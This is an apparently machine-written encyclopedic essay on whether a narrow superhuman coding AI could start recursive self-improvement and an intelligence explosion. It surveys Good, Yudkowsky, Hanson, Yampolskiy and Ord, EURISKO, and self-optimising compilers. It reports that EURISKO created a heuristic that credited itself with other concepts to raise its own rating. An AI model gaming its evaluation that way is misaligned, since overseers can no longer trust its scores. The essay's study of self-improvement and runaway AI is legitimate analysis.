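# Superhuman coding as a route to recursive self-improvement without general superhuman ability

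## What the proposal says and the terms it needs

Recursive self-improvement through superhuman coding is a proposed route to artificial intelligence far beyond the human level. An AI is software, so the proposal holds that an AI much better than any human at designing software could improve itself or build a better AI to replace it, and the improved AI could do the same again. On this view, the process could start without a machine that matches people at everything. The AI could be hopeless at negotiating a contract or interpreting a biology experiment, as long as it was good enough at the work that produces AI systems.

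The proposal is a narrower version of an older argument. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that such a machine could design even better machines, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He called the result an intelligence explosion and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

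Good defines his machine as one that beats people at all intellectual activities. That includes machine design and anything else a machine designer might need, such as weighing evidence or learning an unfamiliar field. The narrow version requires only superhuman skill at machine design, and usually only at software design, which leaves the computer chips as they are. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines that case, a feedback loop running on a constant amount of hardware, and notes that sceptics expect the design and manufacture of chips to hold progress back. Developers might achieve the narrow version sooner because it requires less than Good's, but it needs a separate argument for everything that Good obtained by definition.

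### Self-improvement, explosions and seeds

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves itself or builds a successor, and the improved system is better at making the next improvement. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) distinguishes it from two weaker processes, self-modification and self-improvement. Self-modifying software changes its own code, as some computer viruses do to escape detection. Self-improving software gets better at its task, for instance by tuning its own settings, but doesn't get better at tuning them. A recursively self-improving system "gets better at getting better". Yampolskiy doesn't count adding memory or a faster processor, because that improves the system's performance but not its ability to improve itself; to qualify, the system would have to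 engineer a faster kind of memory.

Yampolskiy also expects a truly recursive system to escape diminishing returns. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term "recursive self-improvement" much more loosely in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He applies it whether people still do almost all of the work or none of it, whether the AI edits its own files or builds an entirely new system, and whether the gains accelerate or soon stop. Ord's usage suits this question better because showing that recursive self-improvement is under way then leaves open how far it will go.

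An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement whose gains accelerate until the systems far surpass humans. Good left the repetition implicit, but Ord explicitly describes a first AI that creates a second, which creates a third, each better at AI research than the one before.

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term seed AI for a system built to understand and rewrite its own design. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he described it as "initially dumber than human" but able to redesign itself, and then to use the intelligence it had gained to redesign itself again. He had argued in *Singularity Analysis* (1998) that the turning point would come when such a system understood its own architecture, meaning the program's main parts, what each does and how they fit together. The glossary of the online forum LessWrong classes seed AI as a form of artificial general intelligence, or AI with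 broad ability. A seed AI may therefore start out weak at everything, including programming.

A narrow super-coder is far better than the best humans at designing and writing software but below human level at many other tasks.

| Starting system | Skill at software design | Ability elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Far above human | Far above human |
| Seed AI | Below human at first, but enough to begin rewriting itself | Below human at first |
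| Narrow super-coder | Far above human | Below human at much of it |

"Far better" can mean faster or cleverer, and a system can be one without the other. In a mailing-list reply, *Re: Geniebusters*, Yudkowsky (1999) imagined a "coder drone" that could not act as architect or foreman of a project but would still, he expected, out-program the entire human race of the day. He then distinguished "incredibly fast but blazingly stupid coding" from coding of a quality beyond any human. A narrow super-coder must meet the second standard because its definition includes design, and a drone that is only fast needs someone else to decide what it should build.

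### The parts of a modern AI system

Whether an AI could improve itself by programming depends on what it consists of, and only part of a modern system is a program in the ordinary sense. Developers begin with training code, which defines a neural network (a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic operations) and a procedure for adjusting it. They supply data, including text, images, computer code and, increasingly, problems whose answers a program can check. They also need computing power, which for the largest systems means many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

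During training, the network makes a prediction, such as the next word of a passage. The training code measures the error, calculates how much each of the network's internal numbers, called weights, contributed to it, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats an enormous number of times. In a later stage, the network attempts whole tasks, and the training code strengthens the tendencies that led to high-scoring attempts. After training, the weights hold most of the system's abilities. Developers build a scaffold around the trained model, which is an ordinary program that gives the model prompts, tools, memory and procedures to follow.

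People, or AI systems working for them, write the training code and the scaffold line by line. Nobody writes the weights, and for the most part nobody can read them as one reads a program. An AI is software, but a good programmer can improve its code much more directly than its weights. A better scaffold takes effect as soon as somebody switches it on, while an improvement to the training code usually takes effect only after a new training run, which requires chips and time. The German magazine Der Spiegel (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as an AI model that programs a more powerful copy of itself. This is a fair summary, although the model would mostly be programming the process that produces the copy. Scientific American describes the mechanics more closely when it names a system's "code, data and training processes" as the things an advanced model might work on.

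Small examples of AI improving AI already exist, and none required anyone to edit weights by hand. Ord lists AI that found better algorithms for training neural networks and AI that designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that makes up most of a network's arithmetic. He also mentions AI helping to write the code for new AI systems. By Anthropic's own count, AI now helps write most of the code the company adopts.

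### Three meanings of "narrow"

Much of the disagreement over the proposal comes from the word "narrow", which can describe what a system learned from, what people use it for, or what it is good at.

A system trained only on code might be brilliant at programming but ignorant of the world its programs serve. Developers train today's leading coding systems on general text first and then add heavy programming practice, so these systems provide little evidence about what training on code alone would produce.

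A system used only for code may still have broad abilities. *The Plan to Singularity* proposed selling AI as a quiet programming tool, first as an intelligent debugger and later as part of the programming language itself. This describes how the AI would be used, but doesn't limit what it could do. A company's programming assistant, for example, can be a narrow product that runs on a general model.

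The proposal needs the third sense, in which a system is superhuman only at code and moderately able elsewhere. Such a system might design software better than anyone, yet follow instructions in English, read research papers and hold sensible conversations no better than a competent person. It has an uneven ability profile, meaning that it is superhuman at some tasks and weak at others that humans find no harder. Older discussions called such a system an "idiot savant". According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosopher Susan Schneider still uses "savant" for one of her two categories of what she calls hyperintelligent AI.

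Confusing the senses of "narrow" produces bad arguments on both sides. A sceptic may object that a program trained only on code could never understand what an AI is for, but that objection doesn't apply to a system that is superhuman at coding and moderately able at other things. An enthusiast may cite today's coding assistants as proof that narrow systems can help to build AI, although the underlying models were trained on a good part of the internet.

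### The four steps

The claim that a narrow super-coder could start an intelligence explosion is really a chain of four claims.

1. A system can be superhuman at software design without general intelligence.
2. Superhuman software design is enough to build a better AI.
3. The gains compound, so that each improved system makes further improvements that do not dwindle away.
4. The result becomes general, with superhuman ability well outside software.

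Each can fail while the others hold. The first fails if good software design depends on understanding what the software is for. Designing a scheduling program for a hospital requires knowing something about hospitals, and designing a mind may require knowing a good deal about minds. Any superhuman designer of AI would then already be general. An intelligence explosion could still happen, but it would be the kind Good described, without the lower requirement that made the narrow version interesting.

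Even a true super-coder may be unable to build a better AI, because AI research takes more than programming. It also requires research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and judging what the results mean, and the experiments themselves take chips and time. A perfect programmer with poor taste would still be implementing mediocre ideas. In a weaker form of the second step, from super-coder to better AI, people supply the missing judgement and the AI does the rest. Yampolskiy classifies such mixed teams as "indirect" recursive improvement, and Ord's definition also includes them. This form is more plausible, but the pace of improvement would still depend on how fast people work.

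Yampolskiy illustrates how the third step can fail with a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. Suppose it is applied to its own source code. In his illustrative figures, the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gain would be zero. The program improves itself more than once, but there is no explosion, because a faster optimiser still applies the same techniques. Proponents need something like what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which Yampolskiy summarises as the claim that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design future AIs. Given that thesis, a chain of slightly better systems reaches superintelligence after enough generations. The narrow version of the proposal needs a more specific thesis, that gains in software design alone bring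 proportionate gains in the ability to produce still better software designers.

The fourth step could fail even if the third succeeded completely, leaving a system that kept improving at programming but remained mediocre at everything else. Proponents answer with domain-specific bootstrapping, in which the system uses superhuman skill in one domain to gain the abilities it lacks. Mathematical models by economists and AI researchers do not settle whether that would work. Ord observes that many of them track how efficiently AI runs on a given stock of chips, which avoids the very hard problem of measuring intelligence. These models describe growth in the amount of AI labour, which Ord calls an "efficiency explosion", but not growth in intelligence itself. Ord thinks they are still useful as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. *Artificial Intelligence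 as Strange Intelligence* cautions that excellent performance on one type of task does not warrant assumptions about broad capacities beyond it. It also holds that failures on seemingly obvious tasks do not, by themselves, show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, so a super-coder's blunders would be hard to interpret too.

The proposal needs all four steps to hold, so moderate doubts about each one add up. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 41%.

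The first and fourth steps are also in tension. In his 1999 reply about the coder drone, Yudkowsky suggested that it might rapidly enhance itself because coding could be "such a general task", and said he personally believed it would. If he was right about coding, the fourth step looks easier, since a system that masters programming has already mastered much of what general thinking requires. But the first step then looks doubtful, because the more general coding is, the less sense it makes to call a system that excels at it narrow.

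## The original argument: an AI that understands its own architecture

Yudkowsky worked out his claim about architecture in 1998, in reply to the philosopher Max More. More was sure that people would eventually build an AI as capable as a human, but he doubted that it would then become far more capable than humans almost immediately. Yudkowsky thought this was the best objection anyone had raised, and he answered it in *Singularity Analysis*. On 7 September, he posted extracts from the essay as *Human AI to superhuman* (1998) on the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology. The economist Robin Hanson objected within a day, and the two argued about it that week and again ten years later.

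### The bottleneck at architecture

In part of his reply to More, Yudkowsky considered what "human level" would mean for a machine. An AI with every human ability would also have a computer's speed and accuracy, so he expected it to be well beyond human level in practice. He imagined merging the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him. The combined player could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and, a fraction of a second later, have the result of examining a million moves. Yudkowsky expected a similar advantage in programming, where an AI might have a built-in sense for code. An AI at human level would then already be a better programmer than it needed to be to improve on human-level abilities.

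He also thought that the rise would begin earlier, while the AI was still below human level. An AI that doesn't understand its own architecture can only tune the parts it has, for example by speeding up the routine that searches through possible plans. It could not work out that it lacked a faculty for analogy, decide how to connect one to the rest of the program, and write it. An AI that does understand its architecture can write new abilities, new architectures or "outright better AIs". Yudkowsky therefore expected development to stall before the AI gained this understanding, perhaps for a long time, while people added computers and adjusted the code. Once the AI gained it, he expected a "sharp snap upwards" that would quickly take the AI past human intelligence.

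In this account, the skill of understanding how programs fit together sets off the intelligence explosion, and general human-level intelligence comes later as one of the results. The essay is therefore a precursor to the narrow proposal, although Yudkowsky did not intend his seed AI to be a specialist. He was also thinking of a mind that people had largely designed and coded by hand, where understanding the program was nearly the same as understanding the mind, which is no longer true of a system built on trained weights.

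### Intelligence, efficiency and power

Yudkowsky described the process in terms of the AI's computing power, efficiency and intelligence. Efficiency is how much intelligence the AI gets from a given amount of computing power. Over short periods, computing power is fixed or has a ceiling, even if the ceiling is the entire internet, so the feedback runs through efficiency and intelligence. A more intelligent AI is better at optimising its own code, which makes it more efficient, and greater efficiency on the same hardware makes it more intelligent.

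Yudkowsky called the point at which this loop sustains itself the Transcend Point. Each gain in intelligence then makes the AI more efficient, and that efficiency adds at least as much intelligence again, or enough to keep the loop going. He used the term Singularity Point for a later stage, when extra intelligence also brings extra power, for instance through better circuit design. For a system that can only write software, the Transcend Point is the relevant one.

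Suppose the first improvement raises an AI's intelligence by 10 points on some scale. In one case, each further gain is half the previous one, and in the other, it is 1.1 times the previous one.

| Rounds of improvement | Total gain when each gain is half the last | Total gain when each gain is 1.1 times the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 33.1 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 61.1 |
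| 10 | 19.98 | 159 |
| 20 | just under 20 | 573 |

The halving gains never total more than 20, however many rounds the AI completes, while the growing gains add up without limit. The dividing line is a ratio of 1, at which the AI gains 10 points every round. For any constant ratio *k* below 1, the final total is 10 / (1 − *k*). At a ratio of 0.9 that comes to 100 points, ten times the first gain, so even a reaction that dies out can greatly improve a system. These totals leave out how long each round takes, which modern growth equations have to include.

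In Yudkowsky's forecast, the ratio changes as the AI improves itself. Before the bottleneck, the AI uses up the obvious optimisations, and each gain in intelligence yields less efficiency than the last. It might get past the bottleneck by "brute time", working ten times more slowly to get the effect of ten times the power, but he thought this might not be enough if the obstacle lay deep in the architecture. After the breakthrough, the AI can create abilities that make further improvements possible, and the ratio rises above 1. The ratio depends both on how much efficiency the AI gains from added intelligence and on how much intelligence it gains from added efficiency. Even a brilliant programmer would therefore stop improving itself if it had nothing left to optimise, or if faster code didn't make it more intelligent.

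Yudkowsky thought that how fast the AI improves after the breakthrough would depend on its spare computing power, which might matter as much as its architecture. In one scenario, a crude seed AI needs a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. If it later became as efficient as the brain, its old level of intelligence would take up only 1% of its hardware, leaving 99% for growth. In the other, human programmers are more efficient than nature and produce a human-level AI with a tenth of a brain's computing power. With no spare hardware and no better techniques than its creators had, that AI could stay at the human level for years, though Yudkowsky thought it would break through within ten years.

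He also strengthened More's case before answering it, noting that all humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might be a coincidence or might mark a barrier that stops every mind at the same place. He answered that genes and the processes of early growth wire human brains, not human intelligence, so a barrier at the human level would show the limits of those processes and reveal little about a mind that redesigns itself. This removes one reason for expecting a halt at the human level, but it isn't a reason to expect the ratio to exceed 1.

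Yudkowsky wrote that he attached "no great force" to the claim that architecture would be the last bottleneck, and called it "just a guess". He repeated several times that More could be right. In his reply to Hanson on 8 September, he explained that the claim combined two guesses. The first was that the key to progress was adding new domains, meaning new fields in which the AI could think, and the second was that the key to adding domains was architecture. He based the first guess on a program called EURISKO.

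### What EURISKO did

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built EURISKO to fix the faults of his earlier program AM, the Automated Mathematician. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that Lenat gave AM 115 basic concepts about sets and several hundred heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "look for extreme examples". By combining and altering concepts, AM arrived at arithmetic, prime numbers and a famous conjecture about primes. After about 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and it began defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even.

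Lenat concluded that AM's heuristics suited sets and were no longer much use in the new fields AM had opened up. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* gives the same diagnosis. The remedy was to have the program explore heuristics as one more subject, which turned out to be much harder than Lenat expected. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that AM made its discoveries by making small changes to code in the programming language LISP. Because LISP has deep ties to mathematics, a small change to the code for a useful mathematical concept often produced another useful concept, but the same changes to a heuristic almost always produced useless rules. He had to devise a new language that spreads each heuristic over dozens of labelled slots, so that altering one slot usually gives a rule that makes sense.

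With that language, EURISKO could apply heuristics to heuristics, including those that altered other heuristics. For instance, it moved from the rule "investigate extreme cases" to "investigate cases close to extremes". Lenat tried it in eight domains, including number theory, computer chip design and LISP programming.

EURISKO's best-known success came in a war game called Traveller, in which players design a fleet of spaceships with a budget of a trillion credits. According to Johnson, Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game and had the program simulate about 10,000 battles, adjusting its fleets after each one. Most human players fielded about twenty agile ships with one enormous gun each. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It won the national championship in 1981. The organisers changed the rules the next year, but EURISKO won again,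 and they asked Lenat not to come back.

Once Lenat had given EURISKO concepts about LISP, the program also modified parts of its own code to make them more efficient. One heuristic that EURISKO created searched for the most highly rated new concepts and entered its own name as their creator, which raised its rating although it did nothing useful. Lenat had written the program's central control loop in a form that EURISKO could edit, hoping it would improve that too. The attempts "always resulted in bugs", which he blamed partly on the program's inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning.

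In 1998 Yudkowsky saw EURISKO's history as a precedent for his bottleneck. The program had stalled because it could not program new domains for itself, and he identified the missing ability as architectural understanding. In *Recursion, Magic* (2008), he called EURISKO perhaps still the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, but said it "ran out of steam". Its changes to itself were either blind or followed simple rules, and too few led to further improvements. This time he said that EURISKO lacked insight, meaning abstract knowledge that lets a thinker skip most of a search.

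Lenat's remark about the control loop supports Yudkowsky's argument better than the failure to add domains, which Yudkowsky himself cited. EURISKO had full access to the code that governed everything else, but could not make useful changes to it. So access to its own source code isn't enough, and a program also needs something like understanding. The history can't show that a program with that understanding would have kept improving itself, because nobody had built one.

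EURISKO was also a single program that worked with its inventor's help. Lenat left it running overnight, then encouraged promising ideas and weeded out mistakes in the morning. He credited the Traveller victory 60% to himself and 40% to the program. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that AM had made super-intelligent machines seem close, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. In *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a LessWrong forum member wrote that as far as he knew nobody had yet confirmed Lenat's results, and wondered whether they had been a "gigantic case of Clever Hans", after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer for cues.

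### A compiler that improves itself

A compiler translates code written by people into instructions that a processor can run. An optimising compiler also makes the translated program faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, somebody could run an optimising compiler on its own code, then run the faster version on its own code, and so on.

*The Plan to Singularity* gave such a program an important place. Yudkowsky credited the idea of a "self-optimizing compiler" to Dan Clemmensen, a fellow enthusiast, and imagined AI that could translate any program, down to raw machine instructions, into a form it understood. It could then understand all of its own code. Yet he didn't expect this to start an explosion. He thought the result would be "a superbly optimized design", perhaps with some new tricks. The next version of the AI might manage all kinds of coding feats but be unable to do scientific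 research or hold a philosophical conversation. He thought an AI's ability to work on itself was necessary but not sufficient, and that the process also needed a "spark of creativity" to start. But he saw a real possibility that he was wrong and that the explosion would begin at this stage.

This counts against the simplest version of the narrow proposal, even though the man who made the point is the one most associated with the broader proposal. The AI he describes is far better at code than any programmer of 1999 and can read itself completely, yet its self-improvement still stalls. If he was right, a super-coder would have to be good at inventing designs for minds as well as implementing them.

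*Recursion, Magic* gave a numerical example of the stall. Like Yampolskiy's self-optimising program, an ordinary optimising compiler run on itself gets faster but gains no new techniques, so a second pass adds nothing. Yudkowsky then considered a compiler whose time limit always cuts short its search for improvements. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, it can look through 20% more possibilities in the same time, and the second pass brings the total gain to 24%. The third brings it to 24.8%, and the total never exceeds 25%. Each gain is a fifth of the last, well below the ratio of 1 that the reaction needs. A commenter on *Recursion, Magic* added that real compilers already use data from a program's past runs to optimise it further, and that the speedups are worthwhile but modest.

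### Hanson's objection from small insights

Hanson asked why a seed AI should find a long run of easy improvements when nothing else ever had. In messages that Yudkowsky quoted and answered on 8 September, he argued that people and societies have been improving themselves for a long time. A smarter creature is better at making any given improvement, but it will already have made the easiest ones, so the two effects work in opposite directions. He added that growth happens across a whole economy rather than inside one creature, and that big, easy improvements are rare, so most progress consists of many small ones.

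Yudkowsky replied that none of these cases has the right structure. Evolution improved something else, human beings, whereas a seed AI would improve itself. He argued that in self-improvement each gain either makes the next one possible or doesn't, so he expected sharp rises separated by bottlenecks and very little slow, steady growth. He held the same view in 2008. According to a wiki summary of one of his posts from that year, reproduced in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, the process would either "flatline, or FOOM", where "foom" is slang for a sudden explosion. The reasoning is sound if the ratio of each gain to the one before could easily be 0.2 or 3, because few processes would then land near 1. If ratios close to 1 are common, for instance because improvements become harder to find about as fast as the system looking for them improves, slow growth is unsurprising.

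On 10 September, Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, argued further that much of AI expertise must consist of small insights that take years to pick up. If AI had advanced through half a dozen big ideas, somebody could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as the experts, which is plainly false. He added that Lenat had drawn the same lesson from EURISKO. Lenat believed that researchers had already found most of the big wins, and that progress now depended on collecting huge numbers of small pieces of knowledge. His next project, Cyc, was an attempt to collect them.

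Yudkowsky replied the same day that "Lenat's wrong." He said Cyc had missed all its major goals, so Lenat had succeeded with a big insight and failed with small ones. He also answered the challenge of the short page by summing up five landmarks of AI in a sentence or so each. His summary of neural networks was to capture a pattern in many small, trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly. He added that general relativity also fits into two sentences, but that understanding them takes years.

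That last remark supports much of Hanson's position. If a two-sentence insight is useless without years of study, an AI would need what people learn in those years as well as the insight itself. Later developments don't clearly favour either man. Neural networks, which were on Yudkowsky's list, came to dominate the field, but they did so by training on enormous quantities of text. That looks a good deal like collecting small pieces of knowledge, except that no person has to enter them.

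Hanson's other argument was that even the great breakthroughs in history changed how fast things could grow and did not abruptly change their level. For example, the number of Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans whose appearance Yudkowsky had called a sharp event, did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. On this view, history gives some support to the idea of another speed-up in growth, but little to what Hanson called "AI gods in a few weeks". He also argued that self-improvement was not new, since a culture changes itself when it changes what it teaches its children.

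Yudkowsky replied that evolution made people smarter, and smarter people produced more culture and larger populations, but their intelligence did not go on to make them smarter still. He described a self-improving AI with the equation y′ = P(y), in which the rate of progress depends on the level already reached. For humans, it depended on something outside, such as evolution. An equation of this form is compatible with almost any outcome, since growth explodes if P rises quickly with y and stops if P falls towards zero. Yudkowsky knew this was only a sketch and said he would bet everything he owned that a real AI would not follow the equation. He ended with a list of his expectations. He put the bottleneck at architecture and the rise to human intelligence in the first part, as results of his model of a seed AI, and the sudden jump to far above human level below a line marked "Begin guesses".

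### UberTool and the computer mouse

When the argument resumed in November 2008, in posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool Corp. The company has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep them secret and use each generation to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He noted that tools have always helped to make better tools, and that now and then a set of them improves very rapidly, but the burst usually runs out. By his count, only three such bursts in human history had a large and lasting effect on the growth of the world economy.

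Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would make people better at thinking, and so at building tools. His team built a working system, and in 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email to a thousand computer professionals. Hanson argued that if any group could have pulled far ahead of the rest of the world, it was this one. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Their tools had not made them radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that seeing today's software would have saved the team, because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up among a large community of makers and users.

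Yudkowsky's answer was that "a computer mouse isn't recursive enough." Most thinking happens in parts of the brain that Engelbart's tools could not reach. If Engelbart expected easier typing and editing to make a writer 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing was struggling with the typewriter, the true gain would be 2%. The same would hold for people inventing better computers, whose best ideas come to them in the shower. Yudkowsky wrote that things might have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

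He also thought that UberTool would fail, because building software and hardware takes an enormous amount of human labour, most of it outside any one firm. A company can't outcompete a world with a thousand times as many brains if a 50% boost in its productivity leads only to a further 10% and then 1%. This changes if the tool is itself a mind and can take over more and more of the work the outside world was doing.

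In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson questioned whether an office worker with a modern computer was only about 10% more productive than one in the 1950s, and asked why only changes to a mind's own architecture should count as recursive. He argued that every invention that opens something new to deliberate improvement also adds ways to improve everything else. Yudkowsky replied that only gains that people can reinvest in making still better tools count, and that most office work contributes nothing to that.

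By that test, an AI that writes software is clearly closer to the IQ-raising mouse than to the real mouse, since the software it writes can be part of the next AI. But Engelbart's tools were also used directly to make more tools. They didn't lead to runaway improvement because they helped with only a small part of the work, and a superhuman coder would face the same limit if most of the work of building a better AI wasn't coding.

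## Can an AI be superhuman at software design without general intelligence?

A coding AI could take over more of the work of building its successor if it could both design and write software. Whether it could design software while staying weak at other things depends on what programming skill consists of. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) argued that people program badly because they have no sense for code. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter who also lacks a visual cortex, the part of the brain that turns signals from the eyes into edges, shapes and objects. This painter would have to work one pixel at a time. An AI's makers could give it a module that perceives code, which Yudkowsky called a codic cortex. He thought an AI with this module might beat people at programming before it reached human-level general intelligence.

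### What a codic cortex would detect

*What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) explains the idea with a program that plays tic-tac-toe. A human programmer reads it line by line, works out what each line does, and constructs an argument that the whole program plays the game. If that argument contains a mistake, someone has to debug the program. Unless the program is very small, the programmer also loses track of the actual code and starts reasoning about what the code should do.

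A codic cortex would take in as much code at once as the AI's working memory allows and pick out features at several levels. A low-level feature might be a line that follows a pointer (a stored memory address) without first checking that the pointer is valid. A guarantee elsewhere in the program that the pointer is always valid would also be a feature. At the highest levels, the module might perceive that a program is modular or elegant, much as a person sees that a knife is sharp before thinking of a use for it. One way to build the module would be to simulate each line on a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, giving a statistical picture of what the line does.

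The module would detect features in code but not write code. The rest of the mind would have to form the concept of tic-tac-toe, connect it to those features, and work back from the concept to new code. Yudkowsky wrote that "a sensory modality by itself is helpless." He didn't count optimising compilers or the chess computer Deep Blue as examples. As he understood it, Deep Blue evaluated individual boards and would never detect a pattern that recurred across its whole search.

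In 2002 he thought that "relatively primitive general intelligence" plus a sense for code might be enough to surpass human programmers. But he also wrote that an AI without significant intelligence would never be more than an optimising compiler, and that nobody could rely on growing a mind from an unintelligent core. The AI he had in mind would be far less capable than people overall but better than them in a few fields. It would count as a narrow super-coder if "narrow" allows for some general intelligence alongside the special skill.

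Yudkowsky also described four stages in an AI's understanding of code. In the lowest, the AI can rearrange a program without changing its method. In the second, it recognises that two differently written pieces of code serve the same purpose. In the third, it can link the usefulness of a mental process to the algorithm behind it, and so try out new algorithms. In the highest, it has a concept of intelligence as the product of the whole system, and can invent a process that adds to that intelligence. A codic cortex would help a great deal in the lower stages, but it's hard to see how one could supply a concept of intelligence.

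A forum post, *Sensory modality for code*, tried to work out how the module would operate, but got stuck on how to label code by what it does. It started from a camera system that tracks robots playing football by discarding almost everything in the picture except the robots' positions. A module for code could similarly group lines into boxes, label each box with its function, and then group the boxes in turn. But condensing a piece of code doesn't separate its function from its form. The same routine, which multiplies two numbers and compares the result with a third, might be checking a patient's dose or a customer's credit limit.

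### The AI-completeness objection

In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall objected more broadly that programming is "AI-complete", meaning as hard as general intelligence itself. He accepted that computers are good at the bookkeeping in programming, but doubted that this advantage extends to the difficult part, which is inventing new concepts and representations and understanding whatever the program is meant to simulate, control or analyse. He thought an AI that could significantly improve its own code would have to outdo a whole sector of very clever people, each a specialist in one of the thousands of techniques that go into an AI. He found it improbable that one part of a mind could be much better at this than the whole mind was at everything else.

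The history of automatic programming gives Hall's view some support. Until the early 1980s, it was a strong subfield of AI, and its researchers wanted a machine to write a program from the same specification a human developer would get. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reported that the subfield then languished and largely disappeared. To explain this, he cited Lou Steinberg's argument that a machine needs arbitrary real-world knowledge to understand any specification much simpler than the program itself. For example, an instruction to send a reminder when a library book is overdue is short because the reader already knows about loans, due dates and holidays.

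Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, drew a related distinction in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*. The essential difficulty of software is working out a program's interlocking concepts, and the accidental difficulty is expressing them in a programming language and getting them to run. If accidental work is a share *a* of the total, a tool that removes all of it speeds up the job by a factor of 1 / (1 − *a*). If accidental work is half the total, the job goes only twice as fast. A tenfold speedup requires it to be nine-tenths of the total, and Brooks doubted that it was still that much.

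A codic cortex would help with more of the difficulty of software design than the tools Brooks had in mind. One of his essential difficulties is that software is invisible. It has no natural shape in space, so people can't picture it as they would a building. A sense for code would directly remedy this. But another of his essential difficulties is that software must conform to rules and institutions that other people have set up, often arbitrarily, and studying the code, however closely, doesn't reveal why a tax rule is the way it is.

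The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur went further in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that a programming team's main product is a theory, an understanding that lets its members explain how the program relates to the activities it supports, why each part is as it is, and how best to change it. He thought documentation could never fully convey this theory. In one of his cases, a group was extending another group's compiler. They had the source code, full documentation and advice from the original team, but they repeatedly proposed patches that ignored facilities already in the design and would have ruined its simplicity. The original team spotted these problems at once.

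Hall, Brooks and Naur make a good case that designers have to understand what their software is for. Their arguments apply less to a coder that only builds AI, since the subject matter of that software is largely computing. Such a coder would need a theory of how networks learn and why training runs succeed or fail, which is a lot of knowledge but much less than everything people know. The term "AI-complete" is also only an analogy with the theory of algorithms, in which researchers can prove that one problem is as hard as a whole class of others, and nobody has proved this for programming.

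### How much intelligence is enough

Loosemore and Goertzel (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, argued that an explosion has one absolute prerequisite, which is an artificial general intelligence smart enough to understand its own design. A machine that could do any household job might count as general, but it couldn't necessarily work in an AI laboratory, and progress would still depend on how fast people think. They therefore dated the start of the explosion from the moment a well-qualified AI "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory".

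The household machine illustrates why they thought generality wasn't sufficient. They gave much less argument that it is necessary. Their definition of general intelligence includes every form of intelligence that people have, so it includes the kind that AI designers use. A system with only that kind would do just as well for their purpose, if such a system is possible.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, wrote that the minimum intelligence for recursive self-improvement is unknown. He thought it was probably around the human level, though he couldn't rule out that a less intelligent system could do it. He also wrote that the human level might be too low, because people have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence. An AI would be in a similar position with its weights, though it could work on the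 training code that produces them.

### General models with uneven abilities

Today's leading coding systems run on general models, roughly as Hall would have predicted. Developers overcame the obstacle that had held back automatic programming by training on a vast range of human writing. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its flagship model, claims leading results in software engineering as well as in web browsing, science and professional work.

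This is only weak evidence that superhuman coding requires the other abilities. Companies have commercial reasons to sell one model for everything, and training on code may itself improve other skills, so the abilities could improve together even if coding does not depend on the rest. The same models are also much better at some tasks than others, including within software work.

### Porting Bun

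In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. The old version had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. He described the project that July in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), where he discloses that he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the AI model. He therefore isn't a neutral witness, although he reports many false starts.

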